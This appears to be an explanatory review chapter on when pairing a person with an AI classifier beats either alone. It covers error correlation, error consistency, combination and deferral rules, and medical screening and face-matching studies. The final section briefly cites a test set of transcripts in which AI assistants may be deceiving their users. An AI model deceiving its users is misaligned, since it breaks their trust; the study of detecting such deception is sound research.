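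### When is a person a better partner than a second classifier?

A hospital that wants a second opinion could buy another classifier instead of asking a person. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues worked out when the person is the better choice.

In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every label that an image could have. The true label scores higher on average than the others, by an amount that represents the judge's ability, and the noise in the two judges' scores can be correlated. A network outputs its scores. A person reports only a label and a level of confidence, from which the model estimates the hidden scores. The pair's combined ability then follows the two-signal formula exactly, including the break-even point. With L possible labels, the pair is right when the true label's combined score beats the other L − 1, which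 happens with probability

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{L-1}\, \phi(x - d_{\text{pair}})\, dx$$

Here φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x.

The team fitted the model to their own dataset, ImageNet-16H. It contains 1,200 photographs in 16 classes, such as bear, oven and truck. Each photograph appears at four levels of distortion, for a total of 4,800 images. The 145 participants classified 200 images each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, so every image received at least six human answers. Five neural networks with designs from the 2010s classified the same images. Each network had four versions, with different amounts of training on distorted pictures.

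At the mildest distortion, the correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. Nearly every network misclassified some images that all six people classified correctly and confidently, and the reverse was true of other images.

For two judges of equal ability, the formula gives a combined d′ of $\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$ times the d′ of each. In an analysis of all the distortion levels, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.71 between networks, 0.62 between people, and 0.33 between a person and a network. With these values, adding an equally good second network raises d′ by 8%, and adding an equally good person raises it by 23%. So the person can be somewhat worse than the second network and still raise d′ more.

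There is a limit to how much worse. The team asked when a person and a network beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a harder test than complementarity. From their formula and correlations, we can calculate that a person who is the weaker judge needs a d′ of at least 72% of the network's. A network that is the weaker judge needs at least 79% of the person's. With 16 classes, this means roughly the following:

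| Stronger judge, right on 80% | Minimum accuracy of the partner | Minimum if their errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Person, 57% | Person, 29% |
| Person | Network, 63% | Network, 35% |

The measured results also indicated that a person and a classifier must be fairly close in accuracy to outperform two people. AlexNet, a 2012 network that did poorly on these images, was not always a better partner for a person than a second person was. Outperforming the better judge alone is much easier. At a correlation of 0.33, the weaker judge needs only a little more than a third of the stronger one's d′, provided the pair weights the two judgments correctly.

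### Different information and different abilities

Two judges can make different errors because they have different information or because they are good at different things. A radiologist may know the patient's history or have last year's scan for comparison, while the program receives only today's image. A program that receives a small crop of a photograph lacks the surrounding scene. Two judges who receive the same pixels can still differ in which patterns they can recognize.

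Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested each kind of difference in a separate experiment. In both, people answered, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer.

The first experiment tested whether people improve on an AI's estimates when they have information it lacks. The AI estimated house prices from the address, the size, and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, with an average error of $163,080. Participants all judged the same 15 houses, some from the same facts as the AI and others with a photograph of each house as well. Without photographs, people's average error was $251,282 alone and $160,095 with the AI's help, which was not a significant improvement on the AI alone. With photographs, people alone were still much less accurate than the AI, with an average error of $200,510, but with its help their error was $148,009,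 clearly lower than the AI's.

Hemmer and colleagues also calculated how much a perfect chooser would have reduced the error by always picking the better of the person's and the AI's estimates. Even without the photograph, when participants had no information that the AI lacked, the reduction was about $43,000 per house, though some of that must come from luck, as with any either-right ceiling. With the photograph, it rose to about $62,000.

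In the second experiment, which was about ability, participants classified 15 distorted photographs from ImageNet-16H with help from one of two networks. The team had trained the ordinary network in the usual way and the other, which they call complementary, on people's answers as well as the correct ones, to improve it on images that people find hard. Each network was wrong on 4 of the 15 images, but on different ones.

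| | Ordinary network | Complementary network |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, wrong | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Network alone, wrong | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Both wrong | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Person after seeing the network's answer, wrong | 24.7% | 14.6% |

The average participant could correct about one of the ordinary network's four errors and nearly all of the complementary network's four. The correlation between the person's errors and the network's, calculated from these figures, was about 0.6 with the ordinary network and −0.3 with the complementary one. The person's and the network's individual accuracy hardly changed, yet the pair made about 40% fewer errors with the complementary network. People also achieved more of the possible correction with the complementary network (89%, compared with 58%), probably because an error on an image that a person finds easy is also easy to notice.

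The experiment shows how much different errors can help, but only on 15 images that the team picked so that the two networks would have equal accuracy and no errors in common. On the whole test set, the complementary network was wrong on 33.75% of images and the ordinary one on 26.66%, so training for different errors had lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The experiment did not test whether the pair would still have done better on an ordinary sample. Prompting a trained model to make different errors seems to do little. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that existing models did not meet the correlation conditions for complementarity on a range of forecasting tasks, and that prompts designed to make their errors less like people's had limited effect.

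A difference in information may last longer than a difference in ability. More training can teach a network to recognize a pattern in the image, but it can't supply a medical history that nobody gives to the network. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe this with a quantity they call information overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. In their model, an AI that draws more and more facts from a fixed pool of sources becomes more accurate, but the overlap stays about the same, because the person already knows roughly the same fraction of each new batch. The AI's value to the person depends on the part that doesn't overlap:

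$$v(\text{AI} \mid \text{person}) = v(\text{AI and person}) - v(\text{person})$$

Here v is the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve with the information. This value can be far greater than the AI's value on its own. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only when they have strong evidence. A doctor's observations and an AI's reading of the laboratory tests might each be too weak to change the treatment alone, but strong enough together.

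A radiologist who glances at a mammogram for half a second differs from the detector mostly in ability, because both look at the same image. The difference is partly one of information when the detector receives a version too small to show the fine detail.

### Different methods can make the same errors

People and neural networks work in different ways, but a pair benefits only if those differences lead to different answers. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compares two sorting algorithms, quicksort and mergesort. They take different steps but always return the same list, so running both would gain nothing.

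To find out whether two judges differ in their answers, Geirhos and his co-authors introduced a measure called error consistency, written κ (kappa). It compares how often the judges are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

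Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. In the example, the person and the classifier were both right or both wrong on 78% of the 1,000 images. With accuracies of 85% and 87%, unrelated errors would make this 75.9%, so κ is about 0.09. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the accuracies are equal, the two judges agree as often as if one copied the other's result, right or wrong, on a share κ of the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

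In 2020 the networks' errors barely resembled people's. Ten observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, consistency (κ) was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. Such pictures exaggerate the difference, because people mostly go by shape and networks of that period mostly went by texture. But consistency between people and networks was also close to zero on line drawings, which have no misleading texture.

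The networks, however, made very similar errors. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, whose designers had modelled it on the primate visual system. On line drawings, κ reached 0.79 between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network with a different pattern of connections. Geirhos and colleagues point out that combining such similar networks brings little benefit.

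Newer networks make errors more like people's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a κ of 0.28 between people and a large network trained on images and their captions, averaged over 17 kinds of distorted or simplified pictures. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.07 from 2020, which came from only one kind of picture. When the team blurred the pictures shown to the network, κ rose to 0.37, closing about half of the remaining gap to the consistency between people. Their explanation is that people can't take in fine detail in a fifth of a second, while the network can. Some of the difference between people and networks in these experiments may therefore come from the short viewing time, and a person who could look for longer might make different errors.

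A higher κ is progress for someone modelling human vision, but it can make a network a less useful partner for a person, as Steyvers and colleagues note. People still differ more from networks than from one another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted pictures by how hard people found them and compared errors at each level of difficulty. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people, but none came close to the consistency between people. Klein and colleagues recalculated the older results for 52 networks with margins of error. The gap between people and machines remained, but most differences between networks were too small to be reliable.

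The pattern also appears with charts. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) found that networks were less consistent with people than with one another. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people with models that handle images and text on six tests of chart reading, and the models' pattern of errors differed greatly from people's on every test.

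A low κ does not guarantee that a pair has much to gain, because it can also result from unequal accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of images and a person on 75%, and the person is wrong on every image that the classifier gets wrong. The person has nothing to contribute, yet κ is only 0.27. If one judge is always right, κ is 0 however accurate the other is. So κ means little without the two accuracies, just as the error correlation means little without the ratio of the two d′ values.

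### Networks that learned from people's mistakes

A classifier that learns from people's answers might also learn their mistakes. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, trained thirteen classifiers on labels from paid annotators, mistakes included, and tested them on 10,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. The annotators were right on about 82% of these images and the classifiers on 85% to 90%.

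Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of each classifier and its either-right ceiling with various partners, from which we can work out the overlap in errors. For a standard classifier that was right on 85.0% of the images, the results are:

| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were unrelated | Either-right ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 81.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 95.8% |
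| Majority of three annotators | 91.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 97.1% |
| Another classifier | 90.0% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 92.3% |

The standard classifier's errors had a correlation of about 0.11 with the annotator's and 0.57 with the second classifier's. This is why pairing it with the annotator had the higher accuracy ceiling, even though the annotator was 8 percentage points less accurate than the second classifier. When the team actually replaced the standard classifier's least confident answers with the partner's, accuracy rose by 5.1 points with the annotator and 2.4 with the second classifier.

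Paid annotators working quickly sometimes click the wrong label on an easy picture. These slips are unrelated to the image, so they could make human perception look more different from the classifier's than it is. A majority vote of three annotators removes many of the slips, but its errors still had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the classifier's, so carelessness is probably not the main reason the errors differ.

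The classifiers still resembled one another when the team trained them on different annotators' labels, and when it used three different network designs. Pictures that people found hard were also hard for the classifiers, but people were nearly as reliable as usual on the pictures where the classifiers had little confidence and most needed help.

### Tumours that only one of them finds

In breast screening the errors overlap more. For *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues ran a commercial program on 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark, nearly all those performed in the region over four years. Two radiologists had originally read each screening, with a third to settle disagreements, and the study compared the program with the first radiologist. There were 2,033 cancers, including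 those diagnosed within two years of a negative screening and before the next one.

The team set the program's operating point to match the first reader's average sensitivity. The first reader flagged 63.5% of the cancers and the program 63.6%, with specificities of 97.7% and 97.5%. Despite these almost identical totals, they disagreed on 23% of the cancers. From these figures, we can fill in the four cells approximately:

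| | Program flagged it | Program missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reader flagged it | 1,057 | 234 |
| First reader missed it | 234 | 508 |

Both missed 508 of these cancers, so the either-right ceiling is about 75%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 270, and the ceiling would have been about 87%. The correlation between their yes-or-no answers is about 0.5. Reducing a score to yes or no hides part of the correlation, so r in the two-signal formula should be higher, about 0.7.

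With a correlation of 0.7, combining two equally good judges can raise d′ by up to about 8%, if the correlation among normal images is similar. The published figures don't show whether it is. If the clinic had recalled every woman whom either judge flagged, between 2.5% and 4.8% of healthy women would have had a false alarm, depending on how many false alarms the two shared. The original process, in which a third radiologist settled disagreements between the first two, flagged 74.0% of the cancers with a specificity of 97.8%. So even choosing perfectly between the program and the first reader would have found hardly any more cancers than the radiologists found together.

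The radiologist and the program probably share some errors because some tumours leave little or no trace on a mammogram. Every judge of the image will miss these tumours, whatever method they use. Only different information, such as another kind of scan, could help detect them.

The disagreements between the first reader, a radiologist, and the program were systematic. The first reader flagged 69% of invasive tumours up to 10 mm across and the program 62%, but for tumours of 21 to 50 mm the program flagged 56% and the first reader 46%. The largest difference was in the 558 cancers found between screenings, of which the program flagged 126 and the first reader 39. Of the 1,475 cancers that screening found, the first reader flagged 1,252 and the program 1,166.

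The comparison favours the radiologists, because they decided which women had further tests at the time. A tumour that only the program flagged counted as a cancer only if doctors found it during the follow-up period. The program may therefore have found more tumours that the radiologist missed than these figures show. When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers from the next round of screening and from the years after it, the program had flagged 35.9% of the total and the first reader 31.5%.

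## How are two separate judgements combined?

When a person and a classifier judge an image without seeing each other's answer, a clinic needs a combination rule, a fixed procedure that turns the two judgements into one. The simplest rules use only yes-or-no answers. Rules that also use confidence can improve accuracy more, but they depend on assumptions about how the two judges' errors are related.

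### Either positive or both positive

When two judges each give a yes-or-no answer, a clinic can choose only what to do when they differ. If it always sides with the same judge, the other's answer has no effect. That leaves two rules: call the image abnormal if either judge flags it, or only if both do.

Suppose the person and the classifier each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Under the either-positive rule, the pair misses a cancer only when both judges miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so sensitivity rises to 96%. But the pair clears a normal image only when both judges clear it, so specificity falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The both-positive rule does the opposite, with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 99%. For a clinic that screens 1,000 women, 10 of them with cancer, the averages are:

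| | Cancers found, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 8 | 99 |
| Either positive | 9.6 | 188 |
| Both positive | 6.4 | 10 |

Overlapping errors weaken both effects. If the two judges always made errors on the same images, either rule would give the same 80% and 90% as a single judge.

The either-positive rule can never lower sensitivity, even if the second judge is guessing. A coin that flagged half of all images at random would raise the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 90%, while cutting its specificity from 90% to 45%. The classifier can also raise its sensitivity alone by lowering its threshold. Higher sensitivity therefore doesn't show that the two judges complement each other, and the pair should be compared with the classifier at the same specificity. If the classifier's scores for positive and negative images follow bell curves of equal width, it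 could reach a sensitivity of about 89% at the pair's specificity of 81%. The pair's sensitivity of 96% is still a gain, but of about 7 percentage points rather than 16.

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) applied both rules to chest X-rays from 920 emergency patients in Türkiye. A commercial program and one emergency physician each looked for eight kinds of finding, such as air around a lung or a broken rib. The physician saw only the image. A CT scan within four hours served as the reference standard. The finding was actually present in 1,232 of the 7,360 judgements.

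| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 73.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Physician alone | 62.0% | 92.5% | 87.4% |
| Either positive | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Both positive | 45.0% | 99.5% | 90.4% |

Both rules were less accurate than the program alone. Compared with the program, the either-positive rule found 210 more abnormalities and raised 434 more false alarms, about two for each extra finding. A hospital that considers a missed finding more than twice as bad as a false alarm would still prefer the rule to the program at its factory setting.

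But the hospital could also lower the program's operating point. By the same bell-curve estimate, the program alone would find about 89% of the abnormalities at a specificity of 90%, so the physician would add only about one percentage point. Damar and Yaman could not check this because they had no access to the program's scores of 50 or below.

A likely reason for this small gain is that yes-or-no answers discard information, counting a faint suspicion the same as a firm conviction. Shared misses do not explain it, because the program and the physician missed 123 abnormalities in common, close to the 127 or so expected if their misses were unrelated. If the physician had rated suspicion on a scale and the errors were unrelated, the two-signal formula would give a sensitivity of about 96% at the same specificity. These estimates are rough because they pool eight findings that differ in difficulty.

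The trade-off between extra cases found and extra false alarms also varied by finding. For air around the lung, the physician caught 5 cases that the program had missed but added 23 false alarms. For partly collapsed lung tissue, the physician caught 38 more cases and added about 67 false alarms, a much better ratio. A hospital could use the either-positive rule for some findings and rely on the program alone for others.

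Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, studied hip fractures in which the broken bone had not shifted, which makes them easy to miss. They compared routine radiology reports with a commercial program on 394 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. Either reading could be "doubtful". When only one was, the combined reading used the definite answer from the other.

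| | Radiologist | Program | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures found, of 197 | 160 | 189 | 195 |
| Fractures left doubtful | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| Fractures missed | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy hips cleared, of 197 | 191 | 188 | 195 |
| Healthy hips left doubtful | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The combined reading missed two fractures, as many as the program alone, although Salzmann and colleagues stress its low miss rate. The radiologists helped with the images that the program marked as uncertain. They recognised all six fractures among them and cleared seven of the eight healthy hips. A hospital that treated every uncertain image as positive would find the same 195 fractures, but with nine false alarms. The combined reading had one false alarm and one unresolved case. The pair therefore beat either alone by sparing healthy people further scans.

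### Averaging ratings of faces

Averaging two ratings keeps the strength of each judgement. An influential early test with neural networks came from face matching, which police and courts use to establish whether two photographs show the same person. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 57 forensic facial examiners, whose conclusions can serve as evidence in court. The examiners had three months and their usual tools, and they rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

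Four neural networks from 2015 to 2017 also scored each pair for similarity. The team rescaled each network's scores to match the human scale, then averaged them with each examiner's ratings. The median examiner had an AUC of 0.93 and the best network 0.96. Averaging that network's scores with one examiner's ratings at a time gave a median AUC of 1.0, higher than averaging the ratings of two examiners.

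A network with an AUC of only 0.76 improved an examiner's results about as much as a second examiner did, although the second examiner was usually far more accurate than the network. This suggests that examiners share errors that the network did not make. The oldest network, with an AUC of 0.68, did not improve an examiner's results.

The test was small, so a perfect median is less impressive than it sounds. It had 12 pairs of photographs showing the same person and 8 showing different people, so the AUC is based on 96 comparisons. The best network got about four of these wrong, and a single misleading pair could account for all four. The team had also chosen some of the photographs because older algorithms failed on them.

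In later experiments with people ranging from novices to professional examiners, averaging helped more when the person and the machine were closer in accuracy, as the two-signal formula predicts. People much less accurate than the machine could still improve its results, and selecting the people most likely to help gave higher accuracy than using the machine alone or averaging it with everyone. Networks from 2017 were about as good as the examiners, but a network far better than any examiner would gain less from the same procedure.

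### Combining a label with probabilities

Averaging requires a rating from the person, but people often give only a label, such as "dog". If the classifier also gave only a label, a weighted vote would always follow whichever of the two had the greater weight, so it couldn't beat the better judge. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) avoid this problem by using the classifier's probabilities for each image and the person's general record of mistakes.

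One method begins by calibrating the classifier, since neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual technique, temperature scaling, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. T is fitted on images whose class is known.

The next step is to estimate the person's confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true class. Someone who often mistakes cats for dogs will have a high number in the cell where the true class is cat and the answer is "dog".

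For a new image, the method multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the chance that the person would give this answer if that class were the true one. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. If the person answers i, the probability that the true class is j is

$$P(j) = \frac{\phi_{ij}\, m_j}{\sum_k \phi_{ik}\, m_k}$$

Here $m_j$ is the classifier's calibrated probability for class j, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the chance that the person answers i when the true class is j.

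Suppose the classifier favours "bear" for a blurry photograph, and the person says "dog":

| True class | Classifier's probability | Chance the person would say "dog" | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.340 | 0.89 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

The combined answer is "dog", with a probability of about 0.89. This person is 17 times as likely to say "dog" for a dog as for a bear, so "bear" would have stayed ahead only if the classifier had given bear more than 17 times the probability of dog. For example, "bear" would have stayed ahead if the classifier had given 0.95 to bear and 0.04 to dog.

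The example also shows why calibration matters. If a classifier gave 0.99 to nearly every answer, right or wrong, the person's answer would almost never override it. Kerrigan and colleagues showed this with versions of one network that gave identical answers with different levels of confidence. The pair's error rate approached the network's as the network became overconfident, and the person's as it became underconfident.

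They tested the method on two image sets: CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet-16H, which has distorted photographs. In both cases below, the person was more accurate than the classifier, and the pair made over a third fewer errors than the person alone.

| Error rate | Person | Classifier | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

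The "person" here is a composite of participants, because each had labelled only a small share of the images and the team picked one human label at random for each image. Fitting the method to individual participants gave similar results.

As few as ten images with known classes were enough for the person and classifier together to beat either alone, even though a confusion matrix for ten classes has 100 cells. So few can be enough because the method starts from an estimate that the person is equally accurate on every class, and about as accurate as the classifier was on its training images. Ten images barely change that estimate, so it reflects little about which classes that person confuses. Someone much less accurate than the starting estimate would probably require more images. A version of the method works without known classes by inferring them from the pattern of answers, but it needs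 more human labels.

This efficiency depended on the classifier's probabilities. When the team kept only the classifier's top label, the combination did not beat the better of the person and the classifier on CIFAR-10H, and it needed many labelled images to do so on ImageNet-16H.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the two sets of numbers is correct only if the judges' errors are unrelated among images of the same true class. If a blurred outline makes a bear look like a dog to both, the method counts the same evidence twice. Kerrigan and colleagues accept that the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, but found only weak dependence in their two datasets. When they replaced the person with a second network, whose errors would overlap more, the pair often did no better than the better network alone.

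Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the method gives wrong probabilities even when the classifier's own are exactly right. Suppose that 70% of the images that look exactly like this one are bears and 30% are dogs, and the classifier gives those probabilities. A person looks at the same image, knows nothing else about it, and says "bear". The chance of a bear is still 70%, because the person has added no information. But the formula raises it to about 98% if the person, overall, says "bear" for 85% of bears and 5% of dogs.

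They therefore predicted that when a person and a classifier rely on the same information, improving the classifier's calibration would not always improve the pair. In their test on ImageNet-16H, the best-calibrated version of a network never produced the best combination. This is consistent with the earlier finding that severe overconfidence and underconfidence are harmful, but it means the ideal setting for the classifier alone may not be ideal for the pair.

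In a study of skin-lesion photographs, Nalisnick and colleagues used programs in place of people. When the stand-in saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body, the pair did best with the best-calibrated classifier. When the stand-in was a copy of the classifier, the pair was most accurate with the worst-calibrated classifier. The multiplication rule is therefore better suited to a doctor who knows the patient than to one who sees only the same image as the classifier. The model by Steyvers and colleagues can allow for shared errors by estimating their correlation, but this requires more data.

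Shared errors become a bigger problem with more people, because people's errors resemble one another's more than they resemble a network's. Multiplying in each person's answer as if it were independent would therefore make the result too confident. *PLACO* (2026) describes a system that combines a classifier with labels from several people, using an approach inspired by the formula above. Simple averaging can still work well with groups. Kerrigan and colleagues cite a 2017 astronomy project in which averaging several people's labels with a network's output gave better results than the people or the network alone.

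### A second person breaks the tie

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure that a clinic can use for yes-or-no decisions without estimating probabilities. One person and the machine answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

The outcome is always the same as a majority vote among two people and the machine, but the second person has to look only at the disputed images. If both people are right, the final answer is right whatever the machine's answer was. If only one of them is right, the machine's answer prevails. With unrelated errors, and with people who are right with probability $p_H$ and a machine that is right with probability $p_M$, the accuracy is therefore

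$$p_H^2 + 2p_H(1-p_H)\,p_M$$

For a vote among three people, $p_H$ replaces $p_M$. So the tree beats the vote exactly when the machine is more accurate than a person. The tree also needs fewer human judgements per image:

$$2 - \left[p_H p_M + (1-p_H)(1-p_M)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that the first person and the machine agree. A vote among people takes more human work because it always needs two people, and a third when they disagree.

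Suppose people are right on 80% of images, the machine is right on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. The tree is then right on 91.2% of images and needs 1.29 human judgements per image, compared with 89.6% and 2.32 for the vote. The tree also beats the machine alone unless the machine is right on more than about 94% of images.

Berger and colleagues then replayed the procedure on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate than the three-person vote in all six. The gain ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for magnified images of skin. The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, and it was also more accurate than votes among 15 people.

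However, the tree was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets, including the rearrest data, where the machine was only slightly better than a person. The tree therefore achieved augmentation but not complementarity. It loses accuracy because it follows the second person on every disputed image. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 90%, with unrelated errors, the machine is right in about 79% of disputes and the second person in only 70%. Correlated errors between people lower the second person's accuracy in disputes further, because that person tends to repeat the first person's mistakes.

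The tree is still useful where a person has to approve every decision, because at least one person has always chosen the final answer. It also gives a hospital some control over the type of error. At its lowest operating point, the machine flags every image, and the tree calls an image positive if either person does. At the highest, the tree calls an image positive only if both people do. In every dataset, the tree found more true positives and raised fewer false alarms than the three-person vote at some setting in between.

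### No rule works for every pair

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no useful rule can be applied to every well-calibrated person and classifier without studying their joint record. They consider fixed rules that take calibrated probabilities from two or more judges and return a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst judge, which is a very weak requirement. Every reliable rule follows the same judge every time, except possibly when another judge is completely certain. Averaging, majority voting and siding with the more confident judge are therefore all less accurate than the worst judge in some cases.

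For example, two hospitals could each have 200 images. The person and the classifier give the same probabilities equally often at both, and only the images' correct labels differ.

| Person's probability of disease | Classifier's probability of disease | Images | Diseased, hospital A | Diseased, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
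| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 | 30 |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated in both hospitals. When the person gives 90%, for example, 90 of the 100 images show disease. Each judge alone is right on 75% of the images.

On the 20 disputed images, averaging gives a 65% probability of disease, so the pair reports disease. Siding with the more confident judge gives the same answer. In hospital A, this answer is wrong on all 20 images, and the pair's accuracy falls to 70%, below either judge alone. In hospital B, it is right on all 20, and accuracy rises to 80%. Calling the disputed images healthy instead would give 80% accuracy in hospital A and 70% in hospital B. Nobody can tell from the two judges' probabilities, however well calibrated, which hospital the clinic resembles.

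The theorem shows that a guarantee requires more than calibration, and Peng and colleagues identify what can meet that additional requirement. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails.

If a calibrated judge gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, following that judge is always safe, so one judge could make the decisions and the other could overrule only obvious mistakes. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the judge may be wrong in exactly the cases where the other disagrees. Few people can offer real certainty. The forensic examiners in the face study gave their strongest "same person" rating to 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people, and their strongest "different people" rating to 1.8% of the pairs that showed the same person.

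Independent errors also help. They can make a majority vote more accurate than its individual voters, and the multiplication rule requires them. But a clinic can't make a person's and a classifier's errors independent just by having them judge separately, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect.

The remaining option is to collect images with known outcomes and count how often the person and the program were each right when they disagreed. In hospital A, a few disputed images would reveal the pattern, but real differences are usually smaller. A clinic needs about 400 disputed images to estimate how often the person is right in a dispute to within 5 percentage points, and it should count diseased and healthy people separately. In the Danish screening data, the radiologist and the program disagreed on about 470 cancers in roughly 249,000 screenings. A national programme could therefore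 collect enough cases, but a single clinic would need many years.

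## Which images should go to the person?

A combination rule needs judgements from both the person and the classifier on every image. With deferral, the classifier decides some images and passes the rest to the person, so each image needs only one judgement. This saves much of the person's time, and the pair can still beat either alone if each gets the images they are better at. But someone has to choose which images go to the person before the person has looked at them.

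### The deferral rule

The pair should pass an image x to the person when the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the person, by enough to justify the cost of asking:

$$\Pr(\text{classifier wrong} \mid x) > \Pr(\text{person wrong} \mid x) + c$$

Here c is the cost of one reading, measured in errors. If c is 0.05, twenty readings cost as much as one wrong answer.

Suppose a clinic has 800 easy images and 200 hard ones:

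| | Images | Classifier right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 784 (98%) | 736 (92%) |
| Hard | 200 | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 904 (90.4%) | 896 (89.6%) |

If the classifier decides the easy images and the person decides the hard ones, the classifier gets 784 right and the person gets 160 right, for a total of 944, or 94.4%. The person reads only a fifth of the images. Those 200 readings result in 40 fewer errors than the classifier would make alone, so asking the person is worthwhile as long as preventing one error is worth five readings.

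If the person's and the classifier's errors were unrelated within each group of images, at least one of them would be right on about 98% of images. Deferral can't reach that ceiling, because it means choosing between them before the person answers, based only on which is usually right on images of that kind.

### When confidence picks the wrong images

Real images don't come labelled as easy or hard, so most systems pass an image to the person when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. This idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between errors and refusals to answer. The standard version treats every refusal as equally bad. If a refusal is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

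In the example, passing on a hard image adds 0.20 correct answers on average, and passing on an easy one loses 0.06. If the classifier passes on its 200 least confident images, the result depends on how many of them are hard:

| Hard images among the 200 passed on | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 40 (a random draw) | 90.2% |
| 46 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% |
| 160 | 93.4% |
| 200 | 94.4% |

If the classifier's confidence is unrelated to how difficult an image is, the person and classifier together do slightly worse than the classifier alone, and the clinic has still paid for 200 readings.

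Something similar happened in the language-model test by Xu and colleagues, where routing by confidence gained only 0.4 percentage points. That is about four more correct answers on 952 questions, far too few to rule out chance. The test used only text. Its questions came from eight collections, including reading comprehension and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving their users, and the team removed questions with linked images.

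Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on the deception transcripts, where a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only about 50% of the time. People's errors also differed most from the model's in two of the three deception collections, so confidence didn't help where people had the most to add. Across all the sources together, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 81% of the time. But low confidence often marked questions that were hard for everyone. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, it was right on 37.7% and the majority of people on 35.2%.

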